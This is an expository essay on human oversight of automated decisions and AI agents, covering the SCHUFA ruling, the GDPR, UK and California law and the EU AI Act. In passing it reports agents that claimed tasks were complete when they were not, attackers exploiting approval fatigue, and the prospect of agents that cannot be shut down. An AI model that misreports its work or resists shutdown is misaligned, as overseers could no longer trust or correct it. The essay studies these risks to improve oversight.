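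The phrase "authority and competence" has spread beyond data protection. Sales uses almost the same phrase to describe when a British public body could lawfully rely on an automated system, and Article 26 of the EU AI Act contains a related requirement for the people deployers assign to oversight.

The Court of Justice of the EU widened the protection in December 2023, in the *SCHUFA* case (C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused a loan to a woman with a poor score. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it explained its method only in general terms and treated the details as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

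The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision where the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. The Court reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, there would be a gap in protection, because the agency would not have to explain its logic to the woman, and the bank would have to explain it but would not have the information. The ruling thus treats a company with no power to grant or refuse a loan as having made a decision about it. In terms of delegation, the Court asked who had ended up exercising the power to decide, whereas the English court in *Lavender* asked whether the minister had given his power away.

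The European Commission wants to relax Article 22. Its Digital Omnibus, a November 2025 package of amendments to EU digital law, would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of situations in which they are allowed. It would also specify that automation can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision. AK Europa and the digital rights network EDRi (2026) object that this abandons the prohibition.

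Governments appear to have shared some of these doubts. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early compromise text in the Council, where the member states negotiate, dropped the change to the structure of Article 22. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported a day later that talks between the institutions could not begin until the European Parliament had settled its own position. On 19 November, LDH's *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs* (2026) still urged legislators not to sacrifice citizens' rights to simplification. As of early December 2026, the original Article 22 remains in force.

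The UK has already moved away from it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, permits most of them as long as the organisation informs people about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but ministers can decide by regulation whether particular kinds of involvement qualify.

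California's privacy regulator chose a more detailed definition. Its regulations took effect in January 2026 and cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions about matters such as housing, jobs and loans. Human involvement takes a system outside the rules only if the person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. Businesses that already use covered technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They will then have to notify people, explain the decision on request and, with some exceptions, let people opt out.

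### A credit officer who never overrides the score

Suppose an outside agency sends a bank's credit officer a score for each loan applicant. The bank's rules allow the officer to approve someone below the cut-off or refuse someone above it. The officer has done neither in three years and 6,000 applications.

Two different kinds of officer could have this record. One opens every file, reads the applicant's explanation and payslips, and concludes each time that the score is right, while the other accepts each score without opening the file. The table applies the tests to both. Delegation doctrine and the Australian tests concern public power, so for those the table assumes that the lender is a public body and that a statute gives the officer the power to decide.

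| Test | Officer who reads and agrees | Officer who accepts unread |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation doctrine | The officer decided | The officer surrendered the power |
| Federal Court of Australia, majority | A decision | Probably no decision |
| Federal Court of Australia, dissent | A decision | A decision, though perhaps an invalid one |
| Guidelines on Article 22 | Probably a human decision | Solely automated |
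| *SCHUFA* | The agency's score may itself be a decision | The agency's score is itself a decision |
| UK Act of 2025 | Probably meaningful involvement | No meaningful involvement |
| California regulations | Human involvement | No human involvement |

Most of the tests distinguish the two officers by what each read and thought, rather than by how many overrides each made. The bank's record of outcomes doesn't show what an officer read or thought.

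The Australian majority's test is less certain than the table suggests. A lender could argue that an officer who accepts an agency's scores without reading them has still reached a conclusion, namely to trust the agency. In *Pintarich*, Celantano never considered the interest at all, so the case does not settle whether trusting the agency is enough of a mental process. On Kerr's approach this would not matter to the applicant, because an approval letter from an authorised officer would count as a decision whatever the officer had read.

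Under *SCHUFA*, even if the careful officer made a human decision for the bank, the agency may have made an automated one before the file arrived, because low scores always ended in refusal. The Court did not define "draws strongly". A bank could argue that it does not draw strongly on a score if it gives real weight to other evidence, even when the evidence and the score agree. But this bank's decisions matched the score in all 6,000 cases, so it would need good records to support that argument.

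The consequences also vary. In the EU, a solely automated refusal is unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies. In the UK, the bank could lawfully rely on the careless officer, or have no officer at all, if it provided the safeguards. In California, many bank loans fall outside the regulations because the state's privacy statute exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law covers. The same test would matter more to an employer whose recruiter had always followed a ranking of job applicants.

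### Formal power or actual use

These differences reflect an underlying dispute about whether to judge authority by the power a person holds or by how they use it.

The first argument for formal power is certainty. Pintarich and his bank could find out whether Celantano was authorised to write to them, but could not know what he had been thinking. A power also does not lapse through lack of use. A president who has never vetoed a bill can veto the next one, and legislators draft bills with that in mind.

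Override rates are a poor measure of human involvement, because officers who rarely disagree with a good tool may be right. Sales (2023), in *Information Law and Automated Governance*, cites research in which the Durham police's risk tool predicted reoffending more accurately than experienced officers did. If a regulator demanded a minimum number of overrides, staff would override the tool to meet it, and some applicants would receive worse decisions. Judges have also become more willing to let a public body apply a policy consistently, as long as it makes exceptions for unusual cases.

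Those who would look at actual use reply that the person is there to deal with exceptions. Some of 6,000 applicants will have a new job, a recent inheritance or an error in the agency's data. If none of this ever changed an outcome, it is hard to believe that the officer was considering it. Sales mentions the risk of "judgmental atrophy", in which people who work with a system gradually stop using their own judgement. A bank that could rely on the job description alone would have no reason to prevent this.

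Formal power seems to be the right test of who may decide, and actual use of that power the better test of whether that person did decide. Neither test is adequate alone, because an employee without authority does not acquire it by studying the file, and Celantano had full authority over the interest but never exercised it. A record of no overrides should therefore not be enough to condemn the bank, but it is a good reason to ask for more evidence. The bank might show how long the officer spends on a file, how often they ask an applicant for more information, and what happened when the payslips and the score conflicted.

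Asking the officer would also help. Celantano wrongly believed that an A$75,000 limit bound him, and a credit officer might likewise think that overrides need a manager's approval, or have seen a colleague reprimanded for overriding a decision. The bank's rules would still give that officer the power to change the decision, but applicants would benefit little from it.

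## Control and oversight: acting on a system and checking it

The bank's rules give the credit officer the power to override a score, but to use it the officer also needs control over the system and the ability to oversee it. If the bank's software sent out refusals overnight, the officer would still have full authority but would lack control, because the letters would have gone out before the officer arrived. An officer who could hold back the letters but could not tell a sound score from a mistaken one would be of little more use to applicants, because that officer could not oversee the system.

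### Preventing failures and finding them

Manheim and Homewood draw on management literature to distinguish control from oversight. They rely on a study of investment fund boards that defines control as the capacity to start, limit or end an action, and oversight as monitoring what others do without doing it oneself. They also use a framework for autonomous weapons to ask whether a measure takes effect before, during or after the system acts, and whether it belongs to operations or to governance.

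On one definition, control is operational, comes before or during the action, and aims to prevent failures. Oversight comes afterwards or is a matter of policy and governance, and it aims to detect failures, repair the damage, or give people a reason to avoid future failures.

In the tenant's case, a setting that blocked any summary whose dates did not match the file would be control, and a monthly count of misread dates would be oversight. The count prevents nothing by itself, but it might lead the court service to switch the setting on. Manheim and Homewood state as a general rule that preventive oversight needs control, because somebody must be able to act on what the overseers find.

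They also distinguish active oversight, in which people examine the system themselves, from passive oversight, in which people become involved later or when something alerts them. The table adds an equivalent from the court service to each of their examples.

| Class | Example | In the court service |
|---|---|---|
| Control before use | Programmed limits, such as the dose range of an infusion pump | The setting that blocks mismatched dates |
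| Control during use | A person who must approve each decision | The judge's signature |
| Active oversight, preventive | Red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail before its release | A trial with deliberately confusing files |
| Active oversight, remedial | An inspector who removes faulty products | A clerk who corrects summaries as they appear |
| Passive oversight, preventive | Anomaly detection that alerts a person | An alert when a claim's value suddenly drops |
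| Passive oversight, remedial | A bank that reverses a fraudulent payment | The tenant's appeal |
| Passive oversight, non-reactive | Reports of accidents and near misses | A register of errors, open to other courts |
| Passive oversight, anticipatory | Incentives to reduce risk in advance | A contract that makes the company pay for errors |

Some measures fit more than one class. Liability, for example, compensates the injured person and gives managers a reason to be careful. Accident reports do not help people already harmed, but they can prevent the same failure from recurring and warn other firms. Manheim and Homewood therefore see a strong public-policy argument against letting companies keep accidents secret or settle claims without admitting fault.

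Control needs either limits defined in advance or a person who can judge on the spot what to allow. A car's fuel injection runs far too fast for a person to supervise, but people accept this because engineers understand it and can specify exactly what it may do. They cannot do the same for a system that works in open-ended situations. Oversight depends above all on the ability to detect failures, and correcting a mistake afterward also requires that its effects be reversible.

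For organisations that have no better measure, Manheim and Homewood suggest simply multiplying the rates of coverage, detection and remediation. If judges open the file for 50% of summaries, notice 70% of the errors there, and correct 90% of those they notice, the result is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 0.32. About two-thirds of all errors would remain uncorrected, despite the seemingly good detection rate.

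### Where the system ends

The table lists the judge's signature as control, but it could also count as oversight. The judge controls the court's decision, since no order exists without a signature, but oversees the tool, which has finished its work by the time the judge reads the summary. Similarly, the factory's quality inspector exercises control if managers count the inspector as part of the production line, and remedial oversight if they do not.

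Where an organisation draws the boundary of a system affects what it must prove. Manheim and Homewood hold that anyone who counts an outside check as control should evaluate the system and the check together. If the court service counted its judges' checking as control, it would have to test the tool in use by judges with forty files each, not in a laboratory. If it drew the boundary around the tool alone, it could set separate standards for the tool's accuracy and the judges' checking, but it could not use the judges' checking to excuse a tool that failed its own standard.

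A change in how a system is used can also remove a check without anyone deciding to do so. Manheim and Homewood describe a self-driving car whose safety plan assumes that a passenger can take the wheel if heavy rain blinds the sensors. The plan fails if parents start using the car to send their children to school alone.

### Oversight with the power to intervene

Many researchers would reject a definition of oversight that leaves out intervention. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports on a summer 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers at Dagstuhl, Germany. The group defined human oversight as monitoring and intervening in AI-supported tasks, typically while the system is running, to reduce risks sufficiently.

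The group named four things that an effective overseer needs: epistemic access, causal power, self-control and fitting intentions. Epistemic access is the ability to find out what is going on, and causal power is the ability to change it. Information and a stop button cannot supply self-control or fitting intentions. For example, a judge who only wants to get through the day's cases has the wrong intentions for the role, no matter how good the court's software is.

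*Keeping an Eye on AI*, which grew out of the same seminar, also includes intervention in its definition of oversight and describes at least three layers. In a hospital, a radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report for one patient works in the real-time layer. A developer who notices that the system's accuracy is slipping over many patients and retrains it works in the systemic layer. In the compliance layer, an officer might use patients' reports to make the hospital have the system retrained. People in all three layers watch and act, but only the radiologist can help the patient whose scan is being read.

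The choice of definition matters most when a rule says "human oversight" and nothing else. Imagine a hospital employee who sees every report the system produces and can log complaints, but cannot change or delay a report. Under the Dagstuhl definition this person is not overseeing the system, so the hospital has broken the rule. On Manheim and Homewood's definition the employee may well be overseeing it, and the hospital has complied unless the rule separately demands control. The wider definition therefore protects patients better when legislators use only one word. (Article 14 of the EU AI Act uses the word in this wider sense.)

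Its disadvantage is that using one word for both monitoring and the power to intervene can hide the absence of one of them. An organisation can point to a stop button as evidence of oversight when nobody on duty would know when to press it. An auditor who examines last year's logs and publishes the results clearly exercises oversight in Manheim and Homewood's sense, but fits awkwardly into a definition that concentrates on the time when the system is running. Legislators can avoid both problems by setting separate requirements for monitoring and for the power to intervene.

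### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" took shape in the debate over autonomous weapons, where participants feared that a machine might attack someone without any person having properly decided on the attack. Requiring a soldier to approve each strike does not help if the soldier cannot check the targets.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions that do not depend on who presses a button. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, restate them as follows:

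- **Tracking.** The system's behaviour responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. If the reasons were different, the behaviour would be different too.
- **Tracing.** At least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and is in a suitable position to bear moral responsibility for what it does.

The court's tool fails the tracking condition for dates because the judge has a reason to compensate the tenant from the day of the first complaint, and the summary gets that day wrong. The tool may also fail the tracing condition, which requires one person to meet both of its parts. An engineer at the company may know that the tool misreads dates but has no part in the tenant's case, while the judge is responsible for the order but may not know about the fault.

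Tracking raises a further problem because people have reasons at different levels. Baum and colleagues borrow the example of a self-driving car that may respond perfectly to the reasons for slowing down or giving way at a particular point. Philosophers call these reasons proximal because they are close to the action. The car may still ignore a distal reason, one that bears on the whole journey, such as the passenger's wish to arrive safely rather than quickly. A person who watched the car brake and turn correctly could miss this failure.

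People can also disagree about whose reasons count. The court service may want speed where the tenant wants accuracy, and a tool that perfectly tracked the court service's wish for speed would not reassure the tenant that it was under meaningful control. Baum and colleagues answer that the relevant reasons come from a person's role. A judge has reasons to get the facts right because that is a judge's job, whatever the individual judge would prefer to do. This answer works well for roles with settled duties, such as judge or doctor, but gives less guidance for a new job such as running a company's AI agents.

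### AI agents and the missing moment of approval

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending machine in its office. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) recounts that Claude found suppliers for drinks that employees wanted, but also sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to anyone who asked. By the end of the month the business had lost money. A later version did much better in the same office, but at the *Wall Street Journal* it lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console.

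The sums were small and the models have improved since, but it's hard to say when a human overseer should have stepped in. A single discount is normal for a shop, and the loss came from a long series of them.

Most of an AI agent's steps look harmless individually. Many products have a person approve each one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an Amazon service with two levels of approval, in which the user either confirms a proposed action or takes over and changes its details before it goes ahead. It also reports that Anthropic and the search company Perplexity regard approval fatigue, in which users get used to clicking "yes" and stop reading, as a core weakness of such prompts. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to exploit this by flooding users with requests or by showing them harmless-looking summaries.

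Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, explain why users struggle to check an agent's actions. The person who approves the actions is usually also the person who wants the task done, so every careful check delays their own work. To check properly, they would have to follow the agent's plan, its choice of tools and its exchanges with other programs, most of which arrive faster than anyone can read. The agent's account of its reasons may also be wrong. Experienced software developers cope by taking shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do what its plan says, or that code is correct if it passes the automatic tests.

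Overseeing a system may also make people worse at overseeing it over time. Mitchell and colleagues apply an argument that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made about industrial automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is for its rare failures. The evidence for this in AI agents is still early, and some of it comes from developers' own descriptions of their work.

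Several agents working together multiply the volume of work that people must review. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the result "oversight saturation" and warns that it can set in long before anything visibly goes wrong. An organisation in this state would have a full record of approvals and no incidents to report, much like one whose overseers were doing their job.

### Setting the rules first and inspecting afterwards

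Baum and colleagues propose moving most of the overseer's work to before and after the agent acts. Their example is the head of a research group who lets an AI agent manage her correspondence. The agent drafts routine replies, arranges meetings, turns down unimportant requests and passes on whatever needs her attention. It handles dozens of items an hour. If it handled forty and she spent a minute checking each, checking would take two thirds of her working day.

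Checking each item would also miss the worst mistake in the example. During one week the agent declines several meetings, each for a good reason, such as a taken slot or a marginal topic. But students tend to ask at short notice, so most of the refusals fall on students who want supervision. The researcher considers mentoring central to her job and would object as soon as she saw the pattern, but she could not see it from any single refusal.

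What Baum and colleagues call anticipatory oversight is a cycle with four steps:

1. **Specify.** The researcher writes down what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, which considerations should guide it when the rules run out, and when it must hand a matter back to her. The agent might have permission to decline interviews but not to send out unpublished manuscripts. It might have to ask before it turned down the same student twice.
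2. **Let the agent act.** She doesn't approve individual steps, but the conditions for escalation bring her back in at the points she has chosen.
3. **Inspect.** She looks at what the agent did over the week as a whole, including any patterns.
4. **Revise.** She changes the instructions in light of what she found, and the cycle begins again.

When the researcher inspects the agent's work, she therefore learns about her own priorities as well as about the agent. She may not have thought to write that students come before journalists until she saw a week in which the agent didn't follow that order.

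This resembles how a good manager delegates to an employee, but a human university secretary already knows a great deal about students, confidentiality and academic manners, and can ask when something is unclear. Baum and colleagues think that the person in charge cannot rely on an AI agent to know all this, and so has to make much more of it explicit. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, shows how much an ordinary instruction leaves out. A user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website has not specified the website, the products, the customers or the acceptable methods. The agent could ask about each of these, but answering every question takes up some of the time that the agent was supposed to save.

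Written instructions also have no effect unless something makes the agent follow them. Baum and colleagues list three kinds of mechanism: training that makes the agent responsive to the instructions, limits built into the agent itself, and outside barriers such as a restricted computing environment or a monitor that triggers a handover. A person must be able to read the records, so a million machine-readable justifications would not count. Changes to the instructions must take effect in time to matter for the next inspection.

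In Manheim and Homewood's terms, setting limits before the agent acts is control, inspecting the results is oversight, and revising the limits in response is control prompted by oversight. Setting limits in advance differs from their "anticipatory" class, which concerns the incentives that later checks create. The proposal needs both control and oversight because, even with excellent instructions, a researcher would learn about the students only by inspecting the results, and could prevent a recurrence only by changing the agent's behaviour.

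A limit in the software also differs from legal authority. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, point out that current technical standards can show that an agent had permission to use a system, but not under what legal authority it acted or whether anyone validly granted that authority. They promote their own registration system as the solution, but the distinction does not depend on that system. If the researcher has no right to share a co-author's manuscript, she cannot give her agent that right by ticking a box in the software.

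### Objections to anticipatory oversight

Baum and colleagues raise several objections to their own proposal. The most immediate is that it could create an illusion of control, because an organisation could produce all the instructions and inspection records without changing anything the agent does. They reply that their requirements make this pretence easier to recognise, but admit that the requirements do not prevent it.

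Another objection concerns luck. Two researchers might write equally careful instructions, and only one might meet an unusual case that the instructions failed to cover. Under the proposal, luck still matters, but it lies in what the researcher happened to foresee rather than in how the agent happens to behave. Baum and colleagues would have her answer for the harm either way, though not necessarily take the blame.

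The method also requires the researcher to spend time every week reading records and rewriting instructions, though she bought the agent because she had no time. Her employer or funder may dictate some of the rules. The students can object to the agent's refusals only if the university recognises their right to object and they have the means to exercise it.

The proposal's most serious limit for lawyers is perhaps its scope. Baum and colleagues consider one person supervising one or more agents. They leave out agents that negotiate with each other, supervision shared by several people, and supervision by an institution. But the deployers that most legislation is meant to cover are institutions, such as banks, ministries and court services. Extending the proposal to them would require deciding who within each institution writes the instructions and who has to read the results.

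Inspection can also come too late. The researcher finds out about the students after they have gone a week without supervision. That may be tolerable, because she can apologise and offer new appointments. But if the agent sends a confidential manuscript to the wrong person, inspection cannot get it back. Conditions for escalation therefore have to be strictest for actions that cannot be undone. The *Singapore Consensus* lists alternatives to approving every step, including flagging irreversible actions, reviewing the agent's plan beforehand and redirecting the agent during the task.

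Inspection also depends on accurate records. Baum and colleagues cite tests in which some working agents reported completing a task when the state of the computer showed they had not. A researcher who read only the agent's weekly report would have missed this. Baum and colleagues argue that nobody should deploy a high-risk agent until the requirements for it can be met.

### Stopping something faster than a person

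Somebody may have to stop an agent in the middle of its work, even if its instructions were good. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the usual tools will be enough when agents work at superhuman speed and in large numbers. An automatic kill switch shuts a system down when certain events occur, so its designers have to predict those events, but people use agents precisely in situations that nobody has fully predicted. A rollback returns a system to an earlier safe state, but there may be no such state once the agent has paid an invoice or sent a letter.

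A button that a person can press at any time, without relying on a list of events, helps only if the person notices the problem soon enough. According to Manheim and Homewood, live monitoring cannot prevent harm that happens before a person can understand the situation and react. For instance, if a mistaken payment becomes final after two seconds and the overseer needs ten seconds to read the alert, a better-trained overseer will not help.

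The organisation can, however, lengthen the time before harm occurs. A bank could hold every payment above a certain amount for an hour, or cap what an agent may spend in a day, just as engineers put fixed limits on a fuel pump. Such measures work for risks that someone can describe in advance, like large payments. They are much less useful against an agent that gives subtly bad advice to a thousand customers. Gardhouse and colleagues add that oversight costs money and reduces the autonomy that made the agent attractive, so deployers will be tempted to oversee it less than they should.

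*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) extends this doubt to future agents that outperform people at most intellectual work. Disabling such agents may become impossible in practice, and sanctions may not deter them, because their motives could be quite unlike those of a person or a company. Kolt presents this as a possibility to prepare for. If it happened, a legal duty to keep a stop button would have little value, since the button might not work.

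### Overseeing a system and overseeing a company

The judge, the radiologist and the researcher each oversee a system they use. When politicians call for oversight of AI, they often mean something different, that the state should oversee the companies that build it. A regulator might ask whether the company had tested the tool on dates, what it did when the tests failed, and whether it told its customers, but it would not read the tenant's summary. Nor could it correct the tenant's order, which is a matter for the judge, who cannot make the company withdraw the tool.

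Manheim and Homewood treat regulatory oversight as a separate class that includes liability, supervision by governments or international bodies, and independent third-party reviews. In their scheme it comes after the event, and its typical weakness is that regulators learn about failures late, sometimes when the damage is permanent. Regulators also rely heavily on what companies tell them, and companies have little incentive to search hard for failures they would then have to report. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that occasional checks will not be enough for agents whose behaviour changes between checks, and that governments already struggle to pay for the necessary expertise.

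A court case can serve the same purpose. On 16 November 2026 the State of California sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. According to Blycha and colleagues, California alleges that the company endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The state is using the court to question OpenAI about how well it supervised its models, rather than asking to supervise them itself.

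The British Prime Minister's call two weeks later for humans to keep control of AI conflates control with oversight. A government does not run most AI systems and could not follow their individual steps, but it can oversee the companies, for example by requiring each of them to demonstrate that it can shut down its own agents. The promise that people will be able to "step in" could refer to users, a company's engineers or public officials. A user would need a way to stop the task, while an engineer would need access to the model and the computers it runs on. An official would need the legal power to order the company to act, and enough information to know when to use it.

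## What the EU AI Act and other laws require of human overseers

The EU AI Act requires providers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can understand, override and stop them. Deployers must choose the people who do this, and public authorities supervise both providers and deployers. The high-risk category covers safety-related AI in products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices, and the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including recruitment, credit scoring, some biometric systems and the administration of justice.

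Most of these duties do not apply yet, because in July 2026 the EU postponed them to December 2027 at the earliest. The postponement did not change the articles on human oversight.

### Which court tools are high-risk

The entry on justice in Annex III covers AI intended to help courts with "researching and interpreting facts and the law" or with applying the law to a particular case. Recital 61, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, repeats this wording but exempts purely ancillary administrative work that does not affect justice in individual cases, such as anonymising judgments. It adds that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". A recital guides interpretation but creates no duty by itself, so a litigant could not rely on that sentence alone.

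The high-risk examples in the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* include a system that analyses the parties' submissions and drafts a judgment, and one that drafts small-claims decisions from templates. The tool in the tenant's claim, which summarises the papers and drafts the order, would therefore be high-risk. The lawyer's chatbot would not fall under this entry, because the lawyer is not a judicial authority and does not act for one.

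By contrast, the Commission says the entry does not cover a system that reconstructs a chronology from the evidence, because such a system organises facts without evaluating them. A chronology tool could still have misdated the tenant's first complaint, but Article 14 would not have applied to it. The Commission acknowledges that mistakes by transcription software may also affect fundamental rights, but does not consider this enough to make the software high-risk.

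A company cannot avoid the entry by splitting a drafting tool into harmless-looking modules, because the Commission assesses their combined effect. Some systems fall within the entry but are exempt because their tasks are narrow, preparatory or corrective, such as a program that compares a judge's finished draft with the file and points out facts the draft does not address. A program that might have alerted the judge to the January letter could therefore be exempt.

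According to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't affect whether an AI system is high-risk under the AI Act, because it doesn't change what the system is for. If a credit officer really makes a bank's decision, that decision falls outside the rule on solely automated decisions in Article 22 of the GDPR. But the scoring system is still high-risk under the AI Act, and the officer becomes part of what the Act regulates.

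### What the provider must build in

The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design and develop high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in normal use and under "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The company that sells the court's tool would struggle to argue that it could not foresee a busy judge signing a draft without reading it.

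Oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system where this is technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For instance, the provider could link every date in a summary to the page it came from and instruct courts to have the judge read the original letters.

Article 14(4) lists five things that the system must enable an overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table illustrates each one using the court's tool, but the examples are not requirements in the Act.

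| The overseer must be able to | What the company could supply | What must come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Error rates for dates in different kinds of document | Time to study them |
| Remain aware of automation bias | A warning beside each summary | Willingness to doubt a plausible date |
| Interpret the output correctly | Links from the summary to the file | Knowledge of housing law |
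| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | An editable draft and access to the papers | The legal power to decide the claim |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | A button that cancels a draft before it goes anywhere | Judgement about when to press it |

Article 14's clauses on understanding, bias and interpretation help an overseer find a problem, and its clauses on overriding and stopping let the overseer act on it. The article therefore covers both oversight and control, but no software feature can give the overseer authority.

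The clause on automation bias requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of the bias. A warning on the screen might achieve that without making anyone check more carefully.

"Safe state" is also hard to define when a system takes many steps. Cancelling an unsigned order leaves everything as it was. But suppose an AI agent has moved a hearing and told the landlord, and a court official stops it before it tells the tenant. The agent has halted, but the tenant may turn up on the wrong day. A safe stop for such a system would have to include a way to find what the agent left half done and either finish or undo it.

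### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. In Baum and Laux's terms, this check is a gate. For other systems, Article 14 allows a switch, as long as an overseer can intervene in time.

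A second reviewer adds more when the two checks are more independent. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms one false match in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only one false match in a hundred (0.1 × 0.1). If the second reviewer sees the first one's answer and always follows it, the rate stays at one in ten. For two people looking at the same blurred photograph, the rate will probably be between these figures.

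The requirement for a second reviewer does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these settings can lead to someone being arrested or refused entry at the border, so the exception could remove the second reviewer where a mistake would do the most damage.

Article 26 restores some protection when police use an AI system to search recorded material for a particular suspect. They generally need authorisation from a court or a qualifying administrative authority, within 48 hours at the latest, and may not take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output. They therefore need something beyond the match to take such a decision, but not necessarily a second officer.

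### What the deployer must organise

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign human oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A bank can give its credit officer this authority by changing its internal rules, but a court service cannot give it to a clerk where the law reserves the decision to a judge.

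The Act does not define "support". A judge with forty files could reasonably argue that it includes time to read them, since competence is of little use if the judge does not read the files. But Article 26 sets no maximum caseload and leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when implementing the provider's oversight measures.

As the deployer, the court service must also monitor the tool. If it has reason to think the tool may present a risk even when judges follow the instructions, it must inform the company and the market surveillance authority (the regulator for products on the market) and suspend use. It must also report serious incidents immediately. To meet these duties, the court service would need a way for judges to report the errors they correct.

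The Act treats a bank's duty to monitor the system as fulfilled if the bank complies with the internal governance rules of EU financial services law. This spares banks a second compliance system, but it makes the protection of loan applicants depend on how well those rules deal with faulty credit scores. Banks must still meet the separate duty to assign competent people to oversee the system.

### Does Article 14 bind only the provider?

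The structure of the Act suggests that Article 14 places obligations on providers. The article belongs to a section of requirements for AI systems, and it requires that a system reach the deployer in a form that enables oversight. Article 16 makes the provider responsible for meeting the requirements in that section. In Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the amended Act, the provision on fines refers to Article 16 for providers and Article 26 for deployers.

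Article 14 is probably best read as binding the provider directly and reaching the deployer through Article 26, which requires deployers to follow the instructions for use and assign suitable people to oversee the system. The argument against this reading is that Article 14 itself describes measures for the deployer to implement, and that its rule on biometric matches concerns action by the deployer. These passages matter, but they don't make every deployer responsible for the design of the product. A court service that put its own tool into service as a provider would have the duties of both provider and deployer.

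The duties of providers and deployers can still leave a gap in oversight. If the company providing a system instructs judges to compare every date with the original document, the court service deploying it must organise its work so that they can. If the instructions only recommend "appropriate human review", the court service has much more freedom. A company whose product promises to save judges' time has little commercial reason to require time-consuming checks. Regulators would therefore need to examine both whether the provider's oversight measures are adequate and whether deployers follow them.

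### Must the overseer perform well?

Article 14 requires that people "can" effectively oversee the system and that its design enables them to act. It doesn't require an overseer to catch a given proportion of errors, so a judge's failure to notice one wrong date does not prove that the company broke the law. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) reads the article as requiring that a person be able to override the system, not merely be present. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, calls this a capability standard.

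But the word "effectively" must add something. If the company tested its tool with fifty judges under realistic conditions and none of them noticed the planted errors, an edit button on every screen would hardly show that judges could oversee the tool effectively. The Act sets no minimum score, but how well judges perform is evidence of whether the design allows effective oversight. Article 26 supports this reading because it requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and support, and people who repeatedly miss obvious faults may lack one of these.

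Bauer is more pessimistic about the evidence available to regulators. They can see that someone was trained and assigned to oversee a system, but these are poor signs that the person could step in when needed, and that ability may fade if the system rarely fails. Testing overseers with planted errors would reveal more than Bauer's account suggests, though an organisation would have to repeat the test, and overseers who knew about it might behave differently.

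Since the EU has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, Bauer considers contracts instead. A firm that sells AI-assisted work could promise to pay the client if the human safeguard behind the work fails. If the client's loss is *v* and the client can prove the failure with probability *θ*, the payment must be at least *v/θ* to cover the loss on average. For a loss of €100,000 and a 50% chance of proof, the minimum payment is €200,000.

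Such a promise may not be enforceable. English courts will not enforce a payment for breach that is out of all proportion to the client's legitimate interest in performance. Bauer argues that keeping a capable person in reserve could count as such an interest, but knows of no court that has accepted this. The proposal also helps only people with a contract. The tenant did not buy the court's tool and so could not negotiate a payment from the company.

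### Evidence for a later check

Unless someone keeps records while a system is running, a forum has little evidence of how it was overseen. Article 12 therefore requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. For remote biometric identification, the logs must also identify the people who verified a match. Under Article 26, deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 13 also requires instructions that cover the system's accuracy, known risks and human oversight measures.

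In the tenant's case, the instructions could show whether the company had warned courts about dates, but the log might not show whether the judge had opened the January letter. A court service would also need to record some of the judge's work to prove careful oversight, and judges who value their independence might not welcome that.

Deployers must inform people when a system listed in Annex III makes or helps make a decision about them. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, those people can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

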